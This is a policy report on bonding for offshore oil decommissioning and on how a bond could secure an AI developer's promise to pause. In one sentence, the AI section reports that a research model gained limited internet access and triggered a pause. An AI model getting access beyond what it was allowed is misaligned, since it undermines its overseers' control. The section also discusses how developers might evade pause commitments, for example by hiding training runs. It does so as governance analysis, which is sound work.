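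The use of credit ratings and reserves has continued since 2020, and the main disagreement has been over former owners. BOEM says its latest proposal returns to its earlier practice of considering former owners' financial strength, and that the 2024 rule "failed to recognize" how much those owners reduce the risk.

GAO closed its 2015 recommendations as implemented after Interior acted on them, but Interior later rescinded the 2016 notice and did not finish the regulations it had planned. In 2024, GAO asked Interior to complete the regulations and require more supplemental bonding. Interior issued the regulations three months later, but BOEM did not collect the additional security. The 2026 proposal would require far less security.

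In May 2025, Interior announced that it would revise the 2024 rule and aimed to finish that year, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management*. It did not publish a proposal until March 2026. The comment period closed that May, and Interior had not published a final rule by late November.

The July 2026 merger of BOEM and BSEE left all existing regulations in force, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. So at the start of December 2026, the rule that Interior had never fully enforced was still in place, and Interior had not adopted the replacement.

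### What the 2024 rule would secure

BOEM estimates that $9.67 billion of liabilities fail the 2024 rule's rating test. Of that, $2.66 billion is exempt because it passes the reserves test, so full enforcement would secure about $7.0 billion.

This is much less than the total cost, because most offshore liabilities belong to companies with good credit. At P70, decommissioning everything would cost $41 billion, but about $31 billion of that is exempt because an owner passes the rating test. Even full enforcement would secure only 17 percent of the total, so a low percentage does not by itself show that BOEM has failed to enforce its rules.

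BOEM's 2024 figure of $6.9 billion was for new security, whereas the 2026 figure of $7.0 billion is for all the security that BOEM would hold. If all of the $3.5 billion in bonds from June 2023 were still in place and counted toward the requirement, full enforcement would add only another $3.5 billion.

### What the 2026 proposal would leave

BOEM estimated the effect of its three main changes separately and then together:

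| Change | Security no longer required if made alone | Annual premiums saved if made alone | Share of the $7.0 billion removed when all three apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count former owners rated BB− or better | $5.8 billion | $484 million | 81 percent |
| Use P50 instead of P70 | $2.1 billion | $175 million | 3 percent |
| Accept a BB− rating for current owners | $0.3 billion | $14 million | 5 percent |

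Together, the three changes would cut the required security by $6.2 billion, to $798 million, and annual premiums from $567 million to $59 million.

The three separate reductions add up to more than $7.0 billion because they overlap. If a strong former owner is liable for everything on a lease, the current owner posts nothing, so BOEM's choice of cost estimate no longer matters for that lease. Changing to P50 would therefore remove 30 percent of the security on its own, but only 3 percent as part of the package. The change would still matter for leases with no strong former owner, where the government most needs security.

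The remaining $798 million would cover about 2.3 percent of the $35 billion total at P50. It is less than a quarter of the supplemental bonds that BOEM held in June 2023. The proposal could therefore let some companies drop bonds they already have, as well as sparing others from buying new ones.

The Independent Petroleum Association of America welcomed the proposal, saying that the 2024 rule would have made independent producers bear most of the costs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*.

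BOEM says that counting former owners would increase the risk to taxpayers only minimally, but it does not calculate the increase. It promises to work on an estimate for the final rule. The omission is serious because counting former owners accounts for about nine-tenths of the reduction in security.

Counting former owners would remove about $5.7 billion of security as part of the package. If both the current and former owners failed to do 2 percent of the work it covered, the public would have to pay about $114 million. Current owners would save more than four times that amount in premiums in a single year. On these rough numbers, BOEM's case looks strong, but the companies would keep the savings and the public would bear the loss. The 2 percent is only an assumption, and the failure rate could be much higher after a long fall in oil prices.

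### Who paid when operators failed

More than 30 offshore oil and gas companies have gone bankrupt since 2009, according to BOEM. GAO counts 37. In most cases, another company took over the decommissioning.

Opportune (2026), a consulting firm's study of BOEM's rules, looked at 12 independent producers that had filed for bankruptcy since the firm's previous study in 2016. Together they had about $8.4 billion in future decommissioning liabilities. Reorganized companies, buyers, co-owners, former owners or a liquidation trust took on almost all of this. The study cites a BOEM report that lists about $109.1 million of orphaned liabilities, or 1.3 percent of the $8.4 billion.

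This supports the independent producers' claim that the public has lost very little. But a company that takes on a liability may still fail to do the work. A count made in 2019, between Fieldwood's two bankruptcies, could have classed the company's liabilities as safely assumed.

The producers' groups are also probably wrong that Fieldwood cost taxpayers nothing. GAO found that Fieldwood's bankruptcies had left orphaned wells whose bonds did not cover the full cost of decommissioning them, so taxpayers might have to pay for some of the work. The amount may be small compared with Fieldwood's total liabilities.

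In the next large case, Cox Oil Offshore and several related companies, including Cox Operating, filed for bankruptcy in May 2023. They had many wells and platforms in the Gulf. In January 2024 GAO did not yet know how the case would end, but warned that it and any future cases could create "potentially enormous" financial risks for the government. The filing shows how much the government can have at stake in one company, but GAO's warning came too early in the case to be evidence of a loss.

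Former owners don't always cover everything, even when they are solvent. Off California, three former owners are maintaining two corroded platforms, Hogan and Houchin, while they appeal an order to decommission them. BSEE found that the platforms also had 21 orphaned sidetrack wells (new holes drilled from existing wells). About $5 million of the cost of decommissioning these wells was unsecured.

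BSEE asked Congress for $30 million for fiscal year 2024 to help pay for orphaned facilities, a little over a quarter of the $109.1 million that Opportune cites. Bud's Offshore Energy called taxpayer-funded decommissioning a "troubling precedent" and asked whether there had been any alternative. The sum is modest, but companies and their lenders may take more risk if they come to expect taxpayers to pay.

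One accident can also cost more than many ordinary bankruptcies. In 2004, a hurricane caused a mudslide that destroyed a Taylor Energy platform and 25 wells and started the longest-running oil spill in US history. Opportune reports $432.5 million of "other financial assurance" related to Taylor, about four times the orphaned liabilities it counts. This money was available to pay for the work, so it was not a public loss. A weaker company without such a fund could have left the government with a bill of that size.

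### Unsecured liability and public loss

The estimates of the offshore problem range from $109 million to $41 billion because they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of decommissioning everything offshore | $35 billion to $41 billion |
| Liabilities on leases whose owners fail the 2024 rating test | $9.67 billion |
| The part of this without enough oil and gas to pass the reserves test | $7.0 billion |
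| Security still required under the 2026 proposal | $798 million |
| Orphaned liabilities that BOEM has reported | $109 million |

Only the last of these amounts is close to a public loss, and it is mostly an estimate of work still to be done. The larger amounts would become public losses only if current and former owners failed to do the work and the security did not cover the cost.

How often former owners can fill the gap depends largely on how many wells once belonged to large companies. In a 2023 study in *Nature Energy*, Agerton and colleagues found about 14,000 wells in the Gulf and its coastal waters that had stopped producing but had not been permanently plugged. They traced who had owned the wells and estimated that plugging them all would cost about $30 billion. About 90 percent of the wells were in shallower water, but these accounted for only a quarter of the cost.

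In federal waters, about 88 percent of the cost was for wells that one of the largest oil companies owned or had once owned. This strongly supports relying on former owners, but about 12 percent of the cost was for wells that none of these companies had ever owned. The study also covered wells in state waters, where BSEE cannot order former owners to act, and it excluded the cost of removing platforms.

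Losses have been low so far, but they may rise. Nearly half of the roughly 8,000 wells and 1,600 platforms still offshore are near or past the end of their useful lives, according to GAO. BOEM says large companies often sell aging properties to smaller, less experienced ones, and that total liabilities are growing as companies build more facilities in deep water. If a small company drills a new deepwater well, no former owner is liable for it. BOEM also reports that losses from bankruptcies have risen recently because of orphaned properties, even though there have been fewer bankruptcies since 2019.

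Counting only public money spent also leaves out the risks of delay. A well ten years overdue for plugging does not count as a loss while its owner is solvent, but it may leak, and a storm could make it much more expensive to plug. Nobody knows how much oil and other fluid old offshore wells are leaking. BOEM commissioned a study of their effects on water and air quality in September 2022.

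## How bonding requirements change what companies do

Financial security pays for decommissioning when a company fails, but it is more useful if it also makes companies do the work on time. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or similar security.

### When a bond deters

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a promise, and if it does, it has a probability *p* of losing a bond worth *B*. A company that cares only about its expected profit will keep the promise if

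*pB* > *G*, which is the same as *B* > *G*/*p*

If the gain is $10 million and the chance of forfeiture is 40 percent, the bond must exceed $25 million ($10 million ÷ 0.4) to deter the company. The threshold falls to $12.5 million at an 80 percent chance and rises to $100 million at 10 percent. Doubling the chance of forfeiture therefore deters as well as doubling the bond does, without tying up more of the company's money.

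In practice, the chance that a company forfeits its bond may be very low. New Mexico has rarely pursued forfeitures, according to *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* (2025). Arscott, an economist, testified for the state's independent oil producers against a proposal for larger bonds.

The bond must also be larger if the company doesn't bear the whole loss or bears it late. If a surety pays the $25 million and can recover only half of it from the company, the bond must exceed $50 million to have the same effect. If forfeiture takes five years and the company discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, a cash bond must exceed about $40 million.

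A smaller bond may be enough if the company has other things to lose. Arscott cites Gerard's *The law and economics of reclamation bonds* (2000) for the view that the best bond is often smaller than the cost of cleanup. An operator that abandons its wells also risks fines, lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the loss of its permission to keep producing. If there were the same 40 percent chance that these would cost it another $20 million, a bond of just over $5 million would deter it from abandoning the wells.

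Arscott notes that operators have done about 95 percent of the plugging in New Mexico themselves, although few of their bonds would cover the cost. That supports Gerard's argument for companies with a future in the industry. A company on its last field has no future permits to lose, so more of its incentive to plug its wells has to come from the bond. Even if a small bond deters most companies from abandoning their wells, it leaves the state without enough money to plug the wells of a company that fails.

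### Bonds for uncertain harm

A regulator can base the bond for plugging a well on what similar wells cost to plug, but some activities have no such record. Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), proposed that a company post a bond equal to the cost of the worst harm its activity could plausibly cause. The regulator would return part of the money as evidence showed that the possible harm was smaller.

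A bond set at the highest damage a new process might cause gives the company a good reason to pay for research. If the damage might be anywhere from $5 million to $100 million, the company posts $100 million. If research later shows that the damage cannot exceed $30 million, the company gets $70 million back, which is worth $5.6 million a year at an 8 percent cost of capital. Perrings explains in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that this matters for activities without precedent, because nobody can calculate probabilities from past outcomes and the only information about future effects comes from research done before the activity begins.

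The same incentive encourages the company to produce research that favors a refund, so the regulator needs a way to check that research. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy described other difficulties in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993). A bond that covers the worst case requires more capital than many companies can raise, even if the harm is very unlikely. The regulator may also be tempted to keep the bond of a company that has done nothing wrong.

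This temptation weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. If a company that keeps its promise still has a probability *q* of losing the bond, the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)*B* > *G*

If a company would gain $10 million from a breach, and has a 40 percent chance of forfeiting its bond after a breach and a 10 percent chance without one, the bond must exceed $33.3 million to deter the breach. If companies that complied never forfeited their bonds, the threshold would be $25 million. If forfeiture is equally likely with or without a breach, no bond is large enough.

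### The Texas rule change

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the Texas law to measure what happens when small producers start having to provide financial security to operate. He was testing for the judgment-proof problem, in which a company takes too little care because it cannot lose more than it owns.

Texas imposed a partial bond requirement in 1991. The legislature made it universal in June 2001, and the new rule took effect in March 2002. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, so the requirement was phased in over twelve months. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, assigns the renewal months, so companies could not choose when they had to comply.

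Most of the companies were small. Among the 8,235 operators that reported production in the six years before the rule, the median operator earned between $86,000 and $251,000 a year, and the smallest fifth each earned less than $26,601, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*. Small operators also held most of the state's least productive leases.

Boomhower measured how many firms left by looking for a jump in the exit rate when the rule took effect, after allowing for oil prices and the time of year. He measured the effect on output by comparing firms that already had bonds with firms that didn't need them yet. A change in the oil price would affect both groups in the same month, so it could not explain a difference between the groups.

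### Which firms left

The rule raised the share of firms leaving in a year by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from small firms. These are the percentages of firms that left each year, among those already producing before 1997:

| Size of firm | March 2001 to February 2002 | March 2002 to February 2003 | March 2003 to February 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
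| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All firms | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

The exit rate for the smallest firms had already risen from 10.0 percent the year before, perhaps because some left as soon as they heard about the law. Exit rates were low afterward, which suggests that the rule also made some firms leave earlier when they would have left soon anyway.

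The small drillers with the worst environmental records were among those that left, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A requirement that drove out careful and careless firms alike would be much harder to defend.

### Output and the environment

Production by the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent when they became bonded. License renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on production, so the bond probably caused the drop.

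Much of this output moved to other companies. The smallest 60 percent of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases in the rollout year, compared with 9.0 percent in adjacent years. For their best leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. The transfers clustered around the date when the seller would have needed a bond. Boomhower concluded that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

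The environmental improvements were larger than the loss of output:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | From about 0.08 to 0.025 |
| Orphan wells left by departing firms each month | From about 16 to 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 23 percent |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down about 69 percent |

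Large firms' violations hardly changed, which is what one would expect if they already had enough assets to care about liability.

### How far to trust the result

The main danger in a before-and-after comparison is that something else changed at the same time. Boomhower found eight other Texas oil and gas rule changes in 2001 and 2002, but they were mostly procedural, such as letting companies file for drilling permits electronically. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which did not change its bonding rule. Relative to Louisiana, exit in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points and blowouts fell by 51 percent, compared with a 66 percent fall when he used the same method on Texas alone. So a national event, such as a change in oil prices, cannot explain most of the result.

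The evidence is strongest for exit and for the output of small firms, because Boomhower could use the exact date the rule took effect for each company. It is weaker for violations and blowouts, which he measured from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any company needed a bond under it. Companies may have improved early to get better terms from sureties, but the timing makes it harder to rule out other causes. He also could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so it is unclear from these data whether the small firms caused the fall in blowouts.

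The figures for orphan wells have a different problem. Boomhower's "after" period starts in March 2003, when every firm still operating had a bond, so firms that quit during the rollout to avoid posting one are counted in the "before" period. If they abandoned many wells as they left, the comparison overstates the improvement and hides harm the rule caused in its first year.

### Why small bonds had a large effect

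Texas well bonds are too small for the threat of forfeiture alone to deter abandonment. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Individual Bond* (2026) still sets the amount for an ordinary well at $2 per foot of depth, or $2,000 for a 1,000-foot well. Plugging a well has cost an average of $23,000 in recent years, according to testimony from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. At that cost, an operator would save $21,000 by abandoning the well, even if forfeiture were certain.

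The bond probably worked more by screening out companies that could not get one. Sureties base their prices on a company's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. An operator with ten wells or fewer can cover them all with a $25,000 bond, but that is nearly a year's revenue for a company at the top of the smallest fifth. If the surety demanded full collateral, many of these companies could not have provided it. The companies that remained needed a surety willing to renew their bonds, which gave them a reason to avoid violations.

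This effect depends on sureties refusing bad risks, and it leaves the state with little money when a bonded company fails. More than twenty years later, Texas still has a large backlog. In August 2025 it had 22,604 inactive wells that did not comply with its rules, slightly more than in 2004. The number of abandoned wells grew by 1,682 in fiscal year 2025, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025). The backlog might have been worse without the bonds, but they did not solve the problem.

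### The case against larger bonds

Arscott's testimony is the most detailed recent version of the oil producers' argument that larger bonds reduce production and cause bankruptcies. New Mexico was considering requiring a $150,000 bond for every inactive or barely producing well. If such wells made up more than 15 percent of a company's total, the company would have to post $150,000 for every well it had.

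A company with one inactive well and nine producing ones would need $400,000 of security. If one of the nine declined enough to count as marginal, the requirement would rise to $1.5 million. The smallest operator Arscott interviewed had little access to surety bonds and posted cash, so it would have to find the whole amount.

A bond also adds a fixed cost to a well whose income is shrinking, so the well stops being worth running sooner. In Arscott's model, a well brings in $100 a year after variable costs, declining by 5 percent a year, and costs $100 to plug. It is worth running for about 11 years if fixed costs are $70 a year, and about 8 years if they are $80.

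Plugging a well early leaves some oil in the ground, but it also removes the risk that the owner will fail before the well is plugged. To try to show how much production would be lost, Arscott tracked vertical wells in New Mexico that would have counted as marginal in mid-2017. Over the next seven years, 1,584 of them produced a total of more than 18 million barrels of oil equivalent, so some marginal wells are worth keeping.

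The other 6,260 wells, about 80 percent of the total, produced fewer than 1,000 barrels each over the period or had no production data. Only 41 percent of these had been plugged, which left almost 3,700 open wells that had produced little or nothing for seven years. Arscott is right that a flat requirement would also apply to some good wells, but the number of unproductive wells left open in his figures explains why the state wanted one.

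In a comment to BOEM, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and six other groups say that the 2024 rule would slow decommissioning by using up money that companies could spend on it (IPAA 2026). This could happen to a company without cash, which may have to choose between paying the bond premium and paying to plug its wells. A company with cash has a reason to plug sooner, because it can reduce its bond by doing so.

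The groups also point out that by the end of 2025, companies had removed more than 80 percent of the platforms ever installed in the Gulf and plugged nearly 90 percent of the wells. This shows that most companies do the work without full security. It is weaker evidence about the remaining facilities, many of which belong to smaller companies than the ones that built them.

Estimates of lost output offshore are only forecasts, because BOEM never fully enforced the 2024 rule. In 2023, Opportune predicted that the rule would reduce production by 55 million barrels of oil equivalent and eliminate 36,000 jobs over ten years. In its 2026 study, which the groups attached to their comment, Opportune predicts that relaxing the rule would save small independents $362 million a year and add up to $14.1 billion to GDP over ten years. To reach $14.1 billion, each dollar saved would have to add almost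 four dollars to GDP, which seems optimistic.

Nobody has produced good evidence of how often bonds cause insolvency. Arscott predicts that some responsible operators would fail and leave more orphan wells. In Texas, many small firms left, but departing firms orphaned far fewer wells once the rule was fully in force. This suggests that a company driven out by a bond often sells its leases instead of abandoning them. But Texas required only a few thousand dollars per well. A sudden demand for $150,000 per well might leave small companies with no buyers, since every buyer would face the same requirement.

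### Selling wells to avoid plugging them

Without adequate bonds, leases often go to weaker companies. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 working paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examined hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year. Low-value wells changed hands more often, usually going to a company smaller than the seller.

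Five years after a transfer, wells that were no longer producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not been transferred, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The gap was widest for wells transferred between small companies.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. A small company with low overheads may profitably keep an old well going when a large one would close it, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But that does not explain why wells that had stopped producing stayed unplugged. Unless the law holds former owners liable, as it does offshore, a large company can avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it to a buyer that will probably never pay that cost.

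Armitage recommends requiring adequate security from the start of a well's life, according to Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*. The first owner can usually afford it, and a buyer that cannot replace the bond cannot take over the well. The drawback is the cost of keeping a bond in place for decades before anyone needs it. At 2 percent a year, a $150,000 bond costs $90,000 over thirty years.

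Utah now bases the amount of security a company must post on its production and its number of at-risk wells, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. This is cheaper for strong companies because it avoids charging every operator as if it were about to fail, but the companies whose wells earn the least will have to post the most security.

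## What an AI pause bond would secure and how large it would have to be

Bonds for wells and platforms secure a duty that the law already imposes. AI developers have no general legal duty to pause, so a pause bond would have to back a promise to pause. Several developers have made such promises, but they wrote the terms themselves and could change them.

### Pause commitments in 2026

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls these promises "if-then commitments". If a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will delay training or deployment until it has certain protections in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published such policies. OpenAI's barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google's was looser because it let the company add other protocols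 instead of stopping.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections at the same time.

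Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the rewriting, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before any pause fell due. A bond that it forfeited only for failing to pause would therefore have achieved nothing if Anthropic could cancel the promise and take its money back. The promise would have to run for a fixed term, and withdrawing it early would have to count as a breach.

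Developers have nevertheless paused some work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

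OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic disclosed in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. These pauses show that developers will sometimes stop without a financial penalty. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI's two general pauses lasted two weeks or less.

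The federal government has not required AI companies to pause. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The one-page accord asks for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, but none of these commits a company to pause. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

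The government can still intervene informally. In June 2026 it effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back another, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group ARI. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for such decisions and says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

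### The nearest existing proposals

No published proposal appears to secure an AI pause with a bond or money in escrow. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, comes closest. Under its plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it, restrict access to similar models and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same with their own similar models, until the danger was understood and the models met a safety threshold.

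In one version of the plan, developers sign a contract and pay penalties if they break it. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer could decide to pay the penalty and carry on, and they doubt that developers would sign. With a pause bond, the developer would deposit the penalty with a third party beforehand. This would make it easier to collect, but the developer could still choose to forfeit the money.

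Two other proposals have similar names but serve a different purpose. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modeled on the bonds insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a specified AI disaster happens, the money goes toward paying for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back.

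AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the coupon is 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

AI risk bonds also use investors' money to compensate victims, but for harm from the unpredictable behavior of current AI systems. Each developer defines the event that triggers a payout. Independent auditors assess how well the developer manages its risks, and investors demand a higher return if they think a payout is more likely.

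Neither kind of bond secures a pause. If a developer ignores a danger threshold, nobody forfeits anything unless a disaster follows, and then the investors lose their money while the developer has lost only the coupon. A poor safety rating could raise the coupon, but on $100 million of cover, a rise from 10 to 14 percent would cost $4 million a year, far less than the billions a developer might gain by not pausing.

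### Why a contractor cannot do the pausing

If an operator refuses to remove a platform, the government can collect the bond and hire a contractor to clear the seabed just as well. It cannot use a bond this way when a developer refuses to stop training a model, because paying another company to pause would leave the dangerous model running.

A court or an agency might be able to order the developer to stop, or a cloud provider might be able to cut off the developer's access to computers. Either would secure the pause without the bond money. The government could spend a forfeited bond on safety research or on defenses against the model, but that would compensate for a broken promise rather than secure the pause.

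A removed platform also stays removed, whereas a developer that has paused can start again at any time. It could stop for four months, see a rival about to release a better model, and resume. Money can therefore help in only two ways. A pause fund can make the pause affordable for a developer that wants to keep its promise, and a forfeitable stake can make breaking the promise too expensive for a developer that doesn't.

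### The pause fund

A pause fund would pay the bills that a developer cannot avoid while it is paused:

fund = monthly unavoidable cost × months of pause

Consider Developer A, a hypothetical company with these monthly costs:

| Item | Hypothetical monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Compute contracts (rented data-center capacity) | $1,500 million |
| Debt service | $250 million |
| Payroll | $200 million |
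| Keeping its models secure from theft | $50 million |
| Total | $2,000 million |

A six-month pause would need a fund of $12 billion, three-quarters of it for computers that might be idle. The fund would also cover payroll, because the company needs its researchers to find out what went wrong and they may leave if it stops paying them. It would cover security as well, because a thief who copied the model would not be bound by the pause.

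The amount depends heavily on what has to stop. If A stops training but keeps selling its existing products, it still has income. Suppose sales contribute $1,200 million a month toward the costs in the table, and A uses half its computing capacity for training. Alaga and Schuett also recommend planning in advance how to use idle computers for other projects. If A could recover half the cost of whatever capacity the pause left idle, a six-month fund would need to be:

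| What stops | Nothing recovered from idle computers | Half the cost recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Training and sales | $12.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Training only | $4.8 billion | $2.55 billion |

The training-only figures need some care because A was already losing $800 million a month before the pause, presumably with investors covering the loss. The pause did not cause that loss, but investors might stop covering it once A stopped improving its models, and the fund would then have to cover it instead.

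A cheaper solution would be to change the compute contracts. If A's suppliers agreed to suspend half of their charges during a pause, the fund needed to cover a pause in both training and sales would fall from $12 billion to $7.5 billion. The suppliers would want something in return, such as a higher price or a longer contract, but A would not have to set aside $4.5 billion that it might never use.

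Reactor owners build up their funds gradually, but that works less well here. A reactor owner usually knows roughly when its plant will close, while A may not know when a pause will come. If A paid in $250 million a month, it would need four years to reach $12 billion, and if a pause came after one year, the fund would cover only six weeks of it. A surety bond could cover the difference from the first day, but at the 8 percent premium that BOEM expects offshore, a $12 billion bond would cost $960 million a year.

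The length of a pause is harder to estimate than its monthly cost. The few AI pauses so far were all short, and the developers themselves ended them. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, a developer resumes when its model is safe enough, not on a set date. A six-month fund might therefore run out before the model was safe enough, and A would then be under the most pressure to restart.

The 2026 record also suggests that unavoidable bills are not the main obstacle to pausing. OpenAI paid for its own short pauses. Anthropic gave up its pledge because of its competitors, and did not cite payroll or compute bills as the reason. A pause fund would help most in a long pause, or for a developer with little cash.

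### The forfeitable stake

A forfeitable stake is money the developer loses if it does not pause. As with a well bond, the stake must exceed the developer's gain from breaking its promise, divided by the chance that it forfeits the stake.

A's payroll and compute bills do not belong in this calculation, because it pays them whether or not it pauses. Its gain is what it would earn by continuing and lose by pausing. Suppose a six-month pause would cost A $3 billion in delayed profits and another $5 billion from customers who switch to rivals and don't come back. If the rivals paused too, A would keep those customers and its gain from continuing would be only $3 billion. These are the amounts the stake would have to exceed:

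| Chance of forfeiture if A does not pause | Rivals continue | Rivals also pause |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | $10 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 50 percent | $16 billion | $6 billion |
| 20 percent | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| 10 percent | $80 billion | $30 billion |

The chance of forfeiture matters as much as the gain. A might lower that chance by hiding a training run, arguing that its model had not crossed the threshold, or delaying payment in court. *Extinction Bounties* proposes fining dangerous AI work and giving the fine to whoever first exposes it, which would give any employee a reason to report a secret project. If a reward like this raised the chance of forfeiture from 20 to 50 percent, the necessary stake would fall from $40 billion to $16 billion.

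Unclear conditions increase the stake required. If A had a 10 percent chance of losing the stake even when it complied, the required stake would rise from $16 billion to $20 billion.

The regulator would also have to estimate A's gain, which A knows much more about. Unlike the cost of removing a platform, the gain from continuing to train an AI model depends on what the model turns out to be able to do and on what rivals release. If A's gain were $12 billion instead of $8 billion, a stake of just over $16 billion with a 50 percent chance of forfeiture would not deter it, because the expected loss would be only just over $8 billion.

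The stake that A could lose by restarting needs to be separate from the fund that pays its bills while it pauses. If one deposit served both purposes, the deterrent would shrink with each bill paid. After four months at $2 billion a month, a $12 billion deposit would be down to $4 billion. With a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, that would deter A only if restarting were worth less than $2 billion, and a rival's coming release might make it worth much more.

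### How the amounts compare with reported figures

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Neither figure is audited, and both project a full year's revenue from a recent period. They don't subtract expenses, and much of the money may already be committed to suppliers.

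If a developer had annual revenue of $70 billion and unavoidable costs equal to that revenue, a six-month pause fund would need $35 billion. This is about the same as BOEM's P50 estimate of the cost of decommissioning every active offshore facility in the United States. The hypothetical $16 billion stake would be less than a quarter of the developer's annual revenue, while an $80 billion stake would exceed it.

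Compute commitments could push the amounts higher. Alphabet planned to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in July. That is over $16 billion a month, compared with $1.5 billion for Developer A's compute. Alphabet's figure is a forecast, covers more than AI training, and includes construction the company could postpone. A company that owns its data centers also faces fewer monthly bills in a pause than one that rents them. A regulator would need to see the payment schedules and cancellation terms in a developer's contracts to calculate the size of that developer's pause fund.

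These sums far exceed the market AI Frontiers expects for catastrophe bonds. Even its upper estimate of $5 billion for the whole industry would cover less than a third of one $16 billion stake. Investors would probably be even more reluctant to guarantee a pause because, unlike a hurricane, a broken promise is the developer's choice.

### When the gain is too large to bond

The stake may have to be larger than any company could post. Suppose owners value a developer at $1 trillion and expect a six-month pause to reduce its value by 5 percent. They would then gain $50 billion by continuing. If continuing carries a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, the stake must exceed $100 billion to deter them, and few companies could leave that much cash in an account.

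The developer could pledge shares instead. In this example, new shares worth a little over 10 percent of the company would be enough. The percentage would be the same for a company worth $10 billion if a pause also reduced its value by 5 percent. But whoever received the forfeited shares would profit from the developer's success. If the government received them, it would have a financial reason to let the training continue.

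Every form of stake is subject to Shavell's limit, that a company cannot lose more than it has. If the chance of forfeiture is 10 percent, no stake can deter a developer whose gain exceeds a tenth of everything its owners could lose. Some developers may believe that building a powerful system first is worth more than that. A stake could more plausibly deter a company from giving in to an ordinary commercial temptation, such as releasing a profitable model three months early, than from joining a race that it thinks will decide its future.

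### Rivals that do not pause

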